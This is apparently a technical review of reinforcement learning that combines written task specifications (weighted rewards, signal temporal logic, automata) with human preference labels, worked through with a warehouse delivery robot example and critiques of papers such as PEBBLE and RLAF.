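# Combining a formal task specification with human preferences to train agents with fewer labels

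## Reward functions, preference labels and what the labels cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward can come from a rule written in advance, or from people who are shown examples of the agent's behaviour and asked which they like better. Written rules tend to leave things out, and people's answers are slow and costly to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to combine the two by writing down the part of a task that is easy to state and asking people about the rest.

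A delivery robot in a warehouse might have to reach a certain shelf within sixty seconds and keep its distance from the people who work there. At any moment the robot is in a state (its position, its speed, where the people are) and chooses an action, such as a change of speed or direction. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

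An engineer might give the robot 10 points for reaching the shelf in time and take away 1 point for every second it spends within a metre of a person. This is a specified reward, a reward function written down before training, also called a prior, proxy, baseline or hand-designed reward. Squeezing past someone in a narrow aisle takes perhaps four seconds at walking pace and loses the robot 4 points, while racing past at full speed takes one second and loses it 1. Training therefore favours the faster pass, even though it doesn't keep the robot at a distance from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual name for this, reward hacking, which means behaviour that scores highly on the reward in use but misses what people wanted. Its examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and agents that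 keep collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal.

The engineer can add a penalty for speed near people, but must then choose its size, and may find that the robot now stops in front of someone and blocks the aisle. A warehouse worker who couldn't write a reward function can still watch two clips and say which is better. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such a person to a sports coach, who can give useful feedback without being able to perform at the athlete's level.

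### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the trajectories.
2. The program picks two segments and shows them to a person as short clips.
3. The person chooses the better one, or calls it a tie, or skips the question. The answer is a preference label.
4. The program fits a reward model to all the labels so far. This is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a reward to each step.
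5. The agent trains on the reward model's output as its reward, its behaviour changes, and the loop starts again.

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people answer. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over segment A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

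$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose that in segment A the robot slows down and swings wide of a worker, that in segment B it brushes past, and that the current reward model gives them totals of 3 and 2. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts a 73% chance that the person picks A. The program scores this prediction with the cross-entropy loss,

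$$L = -\left[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If the person agrees and picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If they pick B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the network's parameters to bring down the sum of these losses, so a surprising answer moves the model more than an expected one. A label concerns only the total over a segment. Which moment in the clip deserved the credit has to emerge from many comparisons in which that moment occurs alongside different others.

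The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step leaves the predictions unchanged if the segments are equally long. The level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and implementers rescale it before training the agent. If the two totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the loss is about 10, and the model will change its rewards considerably to fit that one mistake. A common remedy is to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and the loss on any single answer at 3 or below.

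People may not judge clips by total reward. For example, one clip might show the robot starting far from the shelf and driving straight to it, while another shows it starting beside the shelf and dawdling. If nearness to the shelf earns reward, the dawdling robot has the higher total, yet many viewers would prefer the one that drives straight there. They would be judging by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from where it started. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to judge by either total reward or regret before they labelled 50 pairs of segments. Training people to judge by regret, and then fitting a reward on the assumption that they did, led to near-optimal behaviour more often than using labels from an untrained control group. Training them to judge by total reward, and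 fitting a reward on that assumption, gave comparatively poor results. Most methods in this field still assume that people judge by total reward.

### The 2017 experiments

Inferring an objective from comparisons goes back at least to 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and later work builds on their version. They hid the reward functions of eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games and had contractors compare clips one to two seconds long. The robot tasks took 700 human labels each and the games 5,500. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time.

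On the robot tasks, 700 labels came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The games were harder, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level on human labels. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the standard algorithm with the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent useful feedback before it had passed a car. The same method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 labels in under an hour, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. These results with human labels are single runs, and the labeller was one of the researchers for two of the robot tasks and all the novel behaviours.

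The paper's best-known claim is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This holds for the games. Each question showed two clips of 25 time steps, so 5,500 questions covered at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.55%. The reward model supplied the reward for the remaining steps.

People have to keep labeling new clips while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, it sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that scoring one is good, so the agent played endless rallies. A delivery robot would have the same problem, because clips from its first hour, when it mostly bumps into shelving, don't show how to pass a person politely.

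The paper estimates that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours of work and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same game. It argues that reducing the number of labels further already brings diminishing returns. If all tasks were like these, there would be little reason to add a written specification.

### PEBBLE and the price of harder tasks

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presents a version of the preference-learning loop that needs fewer labels, and many later experiments use it as a baseline. Before anyone is asked to compare clips, the agent explores for a while with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied movement instead of random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, the program also recomputes every reward in the agent's stored experience. This allows the use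 of learning algorithms that reuse old data, which would otherwise train on out-of-date rewards.

PEBBLE used 1,400 labels to match an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. The 2017 method, reimplemented with a newer learning algorithm and allowed up to 2,100 labels, performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The manipulation experiments used many more labels, with 2,500 to 10,000 for simpler tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a window, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into place. At three to five seconds per label, one person would need between 42 and 69 hours to provide 50,000 labels for a single simulated skill.

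A program supplied the labels in the experiments with large label budgets. The human part of the study, in which the researchers did the labelling, took at most an hour. It produced a good example of reward hacking. The benchmark's reward for a two-legged walker gave top scores to an agent that had learned to walk on one leg, while 200 human answers were enough to train a walker that used both.

### Scripted teachers

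A scripted teacher is a program that stands in for the person. It adds up a true reward function, hidden from the agent, over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain why researchers rely on scripted teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods. People answer too slowly for researchers to compare many algorithms over many runs, and a person's true reward function isn't available to measure the agent's final performance. A scripted teacher answers instantly, and its known reward function gives an exact final score.

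*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences still uses a simulated oracle because of cost. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only synthetic labels. When a paper in this field reports that a method needs 500 labels, it usually means 500 answers from a program that responds without hesitation or error.

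In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels ranged from as useful as scripted ones to half as useful, which at worst doubles the number of labels needed. The exception was one task where human labels were more useful, after the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller difference, with an average score of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels. Scores on most tasks barely changed, but one of the two walking tasks dropped from 108 to 91.

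Errors do more harm than such averages suggest. Lee and colleagues built flawed teachers for *B-Pref*. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a third weights the end of a clip so heavily that the first of 50 steps counts for less than 1% as much as the last. PEBBLE and the 2017 method both did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with the two teachers that give wrong answers. Some researchers now routinely add such noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, alters 16% or 28% of its scripted labels.

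Adding random noise to labels is still a poor way to simulate a person who wants something different from what the reward measures. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that in certain comparisons most of its five volunteers chose the segment with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both segments' total rewards. This can only apply to some pairs, since labels that always contradicted the true reward would teach the opposite of the task. But a scripted teacher that labels by the true reward would miss all of these preferences. It would also have favored the one-legged walker, which scored perfectly under the benchmark's reward.

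### Where a specification can help

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, and somebody could have written down the answers to many of the questions beforehand. The contractors of 2017 worked from written rules. For the one-legged robot, their instructions were to look first at whether its centre moved to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. A program with access to the robot's position could apply that rule to thousands of clips in a second.

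A specification is a task requirement written in a form that a program can evaluate on a recorded trajectory. It may be a reward function like the engineer's, an automatic check, a formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about order and timing), or an automaton that tracks which steps of a task are complete. Researchers combine specifications with human preferences in four ways, and the delivery robot can serve as an example for each.

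A program can use the specification to label comparisons, checking which of two runs did better on the deadline and the distance without asking anyone. The specification can also supply a starting reward. The robot gets points for arriving on time, and a correction term, a second function learned from people's answers, adds what the points leave out, such as a smooth ride. A third option is to treat the engineer's reward as a draft, keeping it where it works and using people's answers to correct it where it rewards the wrong thing, such as racing past people. Finally, the specification can fix the requirements but leave their weights open. The deadline and the distance then stay as written, and people's choices determine how many seconds of delay an extra half metre of clearance is worth.

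## Turning a task requirement into a number

Each of these uses requires a program to compute something from a recorded run, such as a reward for each step, a score for the whole run, or a judgment of which of two runs did better. Most specifications in this field are weighted sums of measurements, formulas in temporal logic, or automata. They differ in how much work they take to write and in what information is lost when a whole run is reduced to one number.

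### Weighted sums of features

The engineer's reward for the delivery robot is a weighted sum. To build one, the engineer chooses features, meaning quantities that a program can measure in every state, and multiplies each by a weight:

$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n f_n(s,a)$$

For the robot, f₁ could be the number of metres it has moved towards the shelf in the last second, and f₂ could be 1 when a person is within a metre and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and −2, two metres of progress offset one second spent within a metre of a person. Every weighted sum sets trade-offs like this one, including some the engineer never considered.

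Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Eureka uses GPT-4 to write the rewards instead. GPT-4 receives a simulator's source code and a short description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions in Python. The system trains an agent on each one and ranks the agents with a fitness function, a separate measure of task success that people wrote beforehand. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement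 of 52%.

One of the published functions, for a robot hand that turns an object, is 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty. The distance term is e^(−10d), where d is the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip. It equals 1 at contact and 0.37 at a gap of 0.1, so the constant 10 matters as much as the weight 0.3. The spin penalty applies when the object's rotation speed v exceeds 0.5, and equals e^(−5(v−0.5)). It is largest just above that limit and almost zero at a speed of 1.5, so the agent is barely penalized when the object spins very fast. The search can keep a mistake like this as long as the agent does well on the fitness function. People still have to write the fitness function, and the search can't correct for anything they leave out.

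Without a search, the code is unreliable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model for a single reward function for a small grid world, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over ten runs the agent succeeded 58% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which suggests that most of the functions either worked well or hardly worked at all. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. When the model could revise its code after short trial runs, with warnings about failures of this kind, success rose to 98%, compared with 100% for a hand-written reward. Much of the gain may have come from the warnings alone, because when the first prompt already contained the same advice, none of six differences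 between revising and not revising was statistically significant.

Other recent systems change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate functions in a tree, so the model can go back to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks and has the model write a simpler reward for each.

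A better search doesn't help with behaviour that nobody has managed to put into a formula. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot, which may pull itself along with its front legs, drag its hind legs and still earn a high reward for moving forward. In the paper's system, a second model watches videos of the trained robot and describes what looks wrong, and the first model then revises the code. Human viewers preferred the result in 51 to 63% of comparisons with other systems, which ranges from roughly chance to a modest advantage.

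### Signal temporal logic

The engineer's reward adds up points second by second, but the requirements for the delivery robot concern the whole run. The robot must reach the shelf within sixty seconds and must never come within a metre of a person. Signal temporal logic, a notation from 2004, has operators for both kinds of requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

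A formula starts from predicates. Each predicate is a condition on a measurement, written so that it holds when some function μ of the state is at least zero. If d_person is the distance to the nearest person in metres, "a metre away from everyone" becomes d_person − 1 ≥ 0. If stopping within half a metre counts as reaching the shelf, "at the shelf" becomes 0.5 − d_shelf ≥ 0. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at all times in an interval, and F ("in the future") means that it holds at least once. The robot's task is then

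$$\varphi = G_{[0,60]}(d_{person} - 1 \ge 0)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,60]}(0.5 - d_{shelf} \ge 0)$$

where ∧ stands for "and" and the subscripts give the interval in seconds.

Robustness, written ρ, turns a formula and a trajectory into a number. A program computes it from the inside out with these rules:

- For a predicate at time t, ρ is the value of μ at that time.
- For "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). For "φ or ψ", it is the larger.
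- For "always φ", ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ) over the times in the interval. For "eventually φ", it is the maximum.

"Always" takes the minimum over time because a single lapse breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because a single success satisfies it. For the delivery robot, the first half of the formula gives the smallest clearance during the run, minus 1 metre. The second half gives 0.5 metres minus the closest approach to the shelf. The robustness of the run is the smaller of these two margins.

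If the result is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it. Definitions differ on whether exactly zero counts as a pass. The size is roughly how much the measurements would have to change to reverse the verdict. Robustness is therefore more useful for learning than a plain pass or fail, because it gives a learning algorithm a direction to improve in before any run has succeeded. For example, a robot that keeps clear of people but stops 5 metres short of the shelf gets −4.5, and one that stops 2 metres short gets −1.5.

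### Three runs of the delivery robot

Suppose the robot makes three runs of sixty seconds. All distances are in metres.

| Run | Closest pass to a person | Safety margin | Closest approach to the shelf | Goal margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Run B fails because the robot passed someone at 90 centimetres, and getting closer to the shelf than in the other runs doesn't make up for that. If the engineer instead used a weighted sum, adding the two margins and giving the goal margin any weight above 3, B would come first.

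Run A scores higher than run C, although C gave people 20 centimetres more room. The minimum keeps only the worst margin, so C's score depends only on how close the robot got to the shelf. That score would still have been 0.1 if the robot had stayed three metres away from everyone. Many people would probably choose C, since both runs reached the shelf and a few centimetres there hardly matter.

The same thing happens over time. A robot that comes within 90 centimetres of someone for an instant gets the same safety margin, −0.1, as one that follows a worker at 90 centimetres for forty seconds. The engineer's reward, which takes away points for every second spent within a metre of a person, separates these two runs, but it favours racing past people. The formula neither rewards nor penalises racing past, because it doesn't include speed.

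*Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the minimum as potentially very pessimistic for this reason. One remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with averages. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) builds a score from arithmetic and geometric means and proves that runs that satisfy the formula still score above zero. With such a score, C's extra clearance would raise its result, and B would still fail.

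### Order, size and units

Robustness puts the runs in order (A, C, B) and scores each by how many metres it passed or failed by. Changing the unit of a measurement never changes whether a run passes, but it can change the scores and the order. Suppose a programmer records the distance to the shelf in centimetres and leaves the distance to people in metres. A's margins become 0.2 and 20, and C's become 0.4 and 10, so C now ranks above A, with a score of 0.4 to A's 0.2.

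A mix of units is hard to avoid when a formula covers different physical quantities, and the choice of units changes the numbers a learning algorithm trains on, even if the formula stays the same. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) train a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their formula requires the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. Robustness can't exceed 0.1, the smaller of the two margins, even with the cart centred and the pole upright. If the program measures the angle in degrees, the pole on a centred cart can lean to 11.9 degrees before the angle affects the score. If it uses radians, the 12-degree limit becomes 0.21, and the angle starts to affect the score at about 6 degrees.

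*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score that mixes units has no direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. For the delivery robot, someone might decide that clearance beyond 2 metres makes no difference and divide the safety margin by 2, then divide the goal margin by its largest possible value, 0.5. A's margins become 0.1 and 0.4, C's become 0.2 and 0.2, and C wins. Normalising removes the units, but the chosen ranges now act as weights. Some versions of temporal logic include explicit weights for this purpose.

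How much the size of a robustness score matters depends on how a program uses it. If a program replaced total reward with robustness in the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead of 0.1 metres over C would give a 52% chance that a person prefers A. Converting both margins to centimetres would make the lead 10 and raise the predicted chance to nearly 100%. A program that only checks which run has the higher score would pick A with either unit.

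### Automata and ordered steps

A delivery often involves several steps that must happen in order. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated warehouse task in which a robot fetches a scanner, scans a zone, returns the scanner, picks up an item and delivers it. An automaton can track how far the robot has got.

A labelling function lists the basic statements that are true in each state of the environment, such as "the robot has the scanner" or "the robot is at the dock". The automaton consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states that mark the task as complete, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current one and the latest label. For the warehouse task it has six states, one for the start and one for each completed step. If the robot goes to the dock without the item, the label for delivery never appears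 at the right point, so the automaton stays in its current state.

A designer can draw the automaton by hand or have a program compile it from linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of signal temporal logic whose basic statements are just true or false. Tumova and colleagues give a formula for three ordered events a, b and c:

$$(\neg c\ U\ b) \wedge (\neg b\ U\ a)$$

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so c must not happen until b has happened, and b must not happen until a has. By the standard definition of "until", a and b must occur at some point, but c never has to. If c is the delivery, the designer needs to add "eventually c". Otherwise, a robot that picks up the item and stops will satisfy the formula.

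Alinejad and colleagues score a trajectory by how far it got:

$$\text{score} = w_s N_s - w_d\, d$$

N_s is the number of steps completed in the correct order, and d is the distance from the robot's final position to the location of the next step. The weight w_s has to be much larger than w_d. Suppose one robot completed two steps and ended 6 metres from the third, while another completed one step and ended 1 metre from the second. With w_s = 100 and w_d = 1, they score 194 and 99. With w_s = 3 and the same w_d, they score 0 and 2, so the robot that completed fewer steps scores higher. Once the weight of a completed step exceeds the largest possible difference in the distance term, raising w_s further never changes which run scores higher.

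This is enough for the method, because it uses the score only to rank pairs of trajectories and then fits a reward model to the rankings. An older approach, the reward machine, attaches a numerical reward directly to the automaton's transitions. In the version that Alinejad and colleagues use for comparison, a transition that advances the task adds 1 and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent adds these numbers up, so their sizes matter. If it can end a run early, a step that takes more than ten moves to reach lowers its total, and giving up becomes the better policy. The designer has to choose values that avoid such problems. However, a reward machine produces a usable reward without model fitting.

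One weakness of the progress score is its distance measure. Alinejad and colleagues count grid squares in their grid worlds and use straight-line distance in continuous ones. In a real warehouse, a robot can be 1 metre from an item in a straight line but 20 metres away by the route around the shelving. The score also doesn't measure how the robot moved. Two robots that finish all the steps and stop at the same place get the same score, even if one of them frightened people on the way.

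### Memory and missing measurements

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends on the current state and action. However, the position of a robot that has reached a shelf does not show whether it kept clear of people or brushed past someone on the way. A program that scores finished recordings can check the whole run, but during training, an agent that receives only the current state has no information about its earlier mistakes or which steps it has completed.

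*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a record of recent steps to the state. The record generally has to be as long as the period the formula covers, so a sixty-second requirement checked ten times a second needs 600 past states. An automaton is much more compact, because the agent only needs the automaton's current state in addition to its own. For the warehouse task, the automaton's state is one of six values.

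Robustness creates a further difficulty, since reinforcement learning maximises a sum over time steps and robustness is a minimum or maximum over them. The same paper replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation built from a sum of exponentials:

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta x_1} + \dots + e^{\beta x_n}\right)$$

The error is at most (log n)/β, where n is the number of time steps and β is a constant that the designer chooses. For 600 time steps and β = 10, the error can reach 0.64 metres, which is more than any margin in the three runs. A larger β reduces the error. A matching formula approximates the minimum.

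The paper's main subject is a second kind of margin, temporal robustness, which measures how far a trajectory could shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. A robot that reaches the shelf after ten seconds and one that gets there after fifty-nine can have the same ordinary robustness, because the formula uses time only to define the interval, even though a short delay would make the second robot late. A designer who cares about punctuality therefore has to ask for temporal robustness separately.

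These calculations all assume that the measurements are available. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues treats "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as a basic statement, but evaluating it requires a sensor that locates the human. A simulator can supply everyone's exact position, but a shelf may block a real robot's view of a worker. Robustness computed from the robot's estimate of the worker's position will look just as exact as before. Alinejad and colleagues list full observability as an assumption of their method.

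Other facts, such as whether a worker felt startled, have no sensor. Many fall in between. Sadikoglu and colleagues could check their four-legged robots' gaits automatically from the timing of foot contacts, because someone had worked out when each foot should touch the ground. Even before that, a viewer could see the hind legs dragging.

### What people have to write

None of these specifications comes for free, and the work differs from form to form.

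| Form | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Features and a weight for each |
| Reward code from a language model | A task description, access to the simulator's variables, and a fitness function or another way to judge the trained agent |
| Signal temporal logic | Predicates, thresholds, time intervals, the structure of the formula, and a common scale if the units differ |
| Automaton with a progress score | A labelling of states, the permitted orders of steps, a distance measure, and w_s well above w_d |
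| Reward machine | A labelling of states, the permitted orders of steps, and a reward for each transition |

Tumova and colleagues list several tools that make formulas easier to produce. Some accept structured English or drawings on a map, some learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, and recent ones use language models to translate ordinary sentences. Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous. In "Reach the shelf and stay clear of people for sixty seconds", the sixty seconds could apply to both requirements or only to the second, and each reading gives a different formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation method that preserves such ambiguities instead of silently picking one reading.

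Experts also make mistakes when writing formulas. In the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, one example requires a robot to avoid an epoxy floor and writes this as ¬G epoxy. By the tutorial's own definitions, that means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot could drive on the epoxy all day, leave it once and still satisfy the formula. The formula for staying off it is G ¬epoxy, which has the same symbols in a different order.

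## Letting the specification answer comparisons in place of a person

A program that can score a run can also compare two runs, so it can replace the person in the preference-learning loop. For each pair of recorded runs, the program labels the one with the higher score as preferred. It then fits a reward model to these labels and uses that model to train the agent, as before. The three delivery runs A, B and C had robustness 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, so the labels are A over B, A over C and C over B.

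### Why learn a reward from scores

The program already has a score for every run and could give it to the agent as a reward. If the program uses the scores only to compare runs, just their order has to be right. With a reward machine, the designer also has to get the sizes of the rewards right.

The learned reward also gives the agent a signal at every time step. A score comes only at the end of a run and doesn't show which of 600 time steps contributed to it. If runs in which the robot picks up the scanner usually rank above runs in which it doesn't, the reward model can fit the labels by giving a high reward for the pick-up, and the agent receives that reward as soon as it picks up the scanner.

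The specification can be as simple as a list of priorities. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) ask an expert to rank the available measurements by importance. The program compares two trajectories on the most important measurement. If they differ by more than one standard deviation of that measurement in the collected data, the better one wins. Otherwise, the program moves on to the next measurement. If the trajectories are this close on every measurement, the program discards the pair.

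In one test, Bukharin and colleagues used a simulated road network in which four agents control the traffic lights. The standard reward for this task is a weighted sum of six measurements, including queue length, waiting time and emergency stops. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on this sum than agents trained on the sum itself (p < 0.005). The learned reward can't describe the goal better than the sum that defines it, so it was presumably easier to learn from. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a sum can obscure a large change in one measurement. They also changed the speed of the cars halfway through training. Agents with hand-weighted rewards coped with the change only at a learning rate a hundred times smaller, so they learned slowly and ended with a lower score. Agents with the learned reward kept a high score.

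A list of priorities with margins can produce circular preferences, though. Suppose three runs have average queues of 10, 12 and 14 cars and average waits of 60, 50 and 40 seconds, and the margins are 3 cars and 5 seconds. The 12-car run beats the 10-car run because their queues differ by less than the margin and its wait is shorter. The 14-car run beats the 12-car run for the same reason. But the 10-car run beats the 14-car run because its queue is 4 cars shorter, which exceeds the margin. No reward function can reproduce all three labels, so the reward model must get at least one wrong. Robustness and the progress score avoid this problem because they give each run a single number, so the runs always have a consistent order.

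### Reinforcement learning from automaton feedback

Alinejad and colleagues rank trajectories with the automaton's progress score. They fit the reward model with a margin ranking loss instead of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \sum_{(\tau_p,\tau_n)} \max\bigl(0,\ m - (R(\tau_p) - R(\tau_n))\bigr)$$

Here τ_p is the preferred trajectory of a pair and τ_n the other one, R is the model's total reward for a trajectory (with later rewards counting slightly less), and m is a margin the designer chooses. With m = 1, if the preferred trajectory's total is 3 and the other's is 2.5, the loss is 0.5. If the other's total is 1.5, the loss is 0 and the pair no longer affects the model. The cross-entropy loss never reaches 0, so training with it keeps widening the gap between the totals.

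The reward model receives the automaton's state along with the state of the environment, so it can give a high reward for entering the dock after the robot has picked up the item and a low reward for entering it before then.

In the static version, an agent that moves at random produces all the trajectories. The program labels pairs of them, fits the reward model once, and then trains an agent on it. Random movement rarely gets far into a task with five ordered steps, so few labels will concern the later steps. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected all their human labels at the start. The dynamic version repeats the loop with trajectories from the current agent until the agent's performance stops changing. The extra rounds take more computation but no human time, because the program does the labelling.

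The experiments cover six small simulated environments:

| Environment | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest | 5 × 5 grid | Gather wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest | 7 × 7 grid | Use a key to get a sword from a chest, find a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6 × 6 grid | Alternate between collecting wood and visiting a factory until there are three tools, then go home |
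| Building Bridge | 8 × 8 grid | Collect wood and iron in either order, then go to a factory |
| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions, 9 state variables | Collect three items in order and return to base with limited energy |
| Warehouse Robotics | 6 × 8 area, 12 state variables | Fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it |

Alinejad and colleagues compare the two versions with four methods that turn the task into numerical rewards directly. One gives hand-written rewards of 3 points for each task step in the right order, −1 for a step out of order, 9 for reaching the goal after all the steps, and −0.1 per move. Another gives 1 point for each advance in the automaton and −0.1 otherwise. The other two are a reward machine and LPOPL, which derives bonuses from a temporal logic formula.

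The experiments tracked reward relative to the number of moves made so far in training. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the four grid worlds. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often ahead of the baselines. Both beat every baseline in Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics, and the results were similar when the researchers replaced the grids with continuous planes. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

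It's also unclear how much of the advantage comes from ranking. The progress score includes the distance to the next task step, so the reward model can learn to reward each move in the right direction. As the paper describes them, the baselines don't have this information. An agent with the reward machine loses 0.1 points per move until it happens to find the first item. Adding the same distance term to a baseline would show whether ranking itself helps, but the paper doesn't test this.

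The baselines are also described inconsistently. The reward for each advance of the reward machine is 1 point in the main text but 5 in the appendix. For LPOPL, the printed formula bases the bonus on the number of task steps still missing, so the agent would lose about 1 point for completing a step. The surrounding text describes the opposite, which suggests a misprint, but if the program followed the formula, this baseline would have been seriously handicapped.

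A variant of the score adds values learned by an earlier agent, the teacher, on a small version of the task. For each transition of the automaton, the program records the teacher's average estimate of the total reward still to come. It adds these averages to the score when it ranks a new agent's trajectories in a larger grid of up to 20 × 20. Agents trained with the teacher's values learned faster than agents trained without them in all four grid worlds. However, the teacher needs a numerical reward of its own, so the variant brings back some of the reward design that ranking is meant to avoid.

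The paper reports figures on the quality of the rankings only for this variant, in Dungeon Quest. Across 200 trajectories, the variant's score correlated at 0.87 with the reward collected and at 0.92 with the number of completed task steps. The paper's formula for the score counts completed steps, which explains part of the second correlation. In a more demanding test, the agent started 50 new runs from the point where each of 200 unfinished trajectories had stopped. It completed the task in 94% of the runs that continued trajectories with above-median scores, compared with 73% of the rest.

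### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the trained agent comes close to the best possible result. The theorem concerns a finite environment and makes four assumptions:

1. Whenever the automaton's ranking puts one trajectory above another, its true return (its total under the real objective) is higher by at least a fixed amount δ₀ > 0.
2. The reward model is flexible enough to represent the true order.
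3. After training, the reward model's total is within ε_r of the true return for most trajectories.
4. The learning algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The conclusion is that, with high probability,

$$V(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi} V(\pi) - (\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_t)$$

where V is the expected true return, π̂ is the trained policy and ε_t stands for any remaining error.

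Assumption 1 already includes the claim a sceptic would question, that the automaton ranks trajectories in the same order as the true objective. In the warehouse, the assumption fails if one robot gets a little further through the task than another by frightening people. It fails even for the simplest true objective, a return of 1 for a completed delivery and 0 for anything else, because the automaton ranks a robot that completed two steps above one that completed only one, while both have a return of 0. For the assumption to hold, the true objective has to reward partial progress in the same order as the score.

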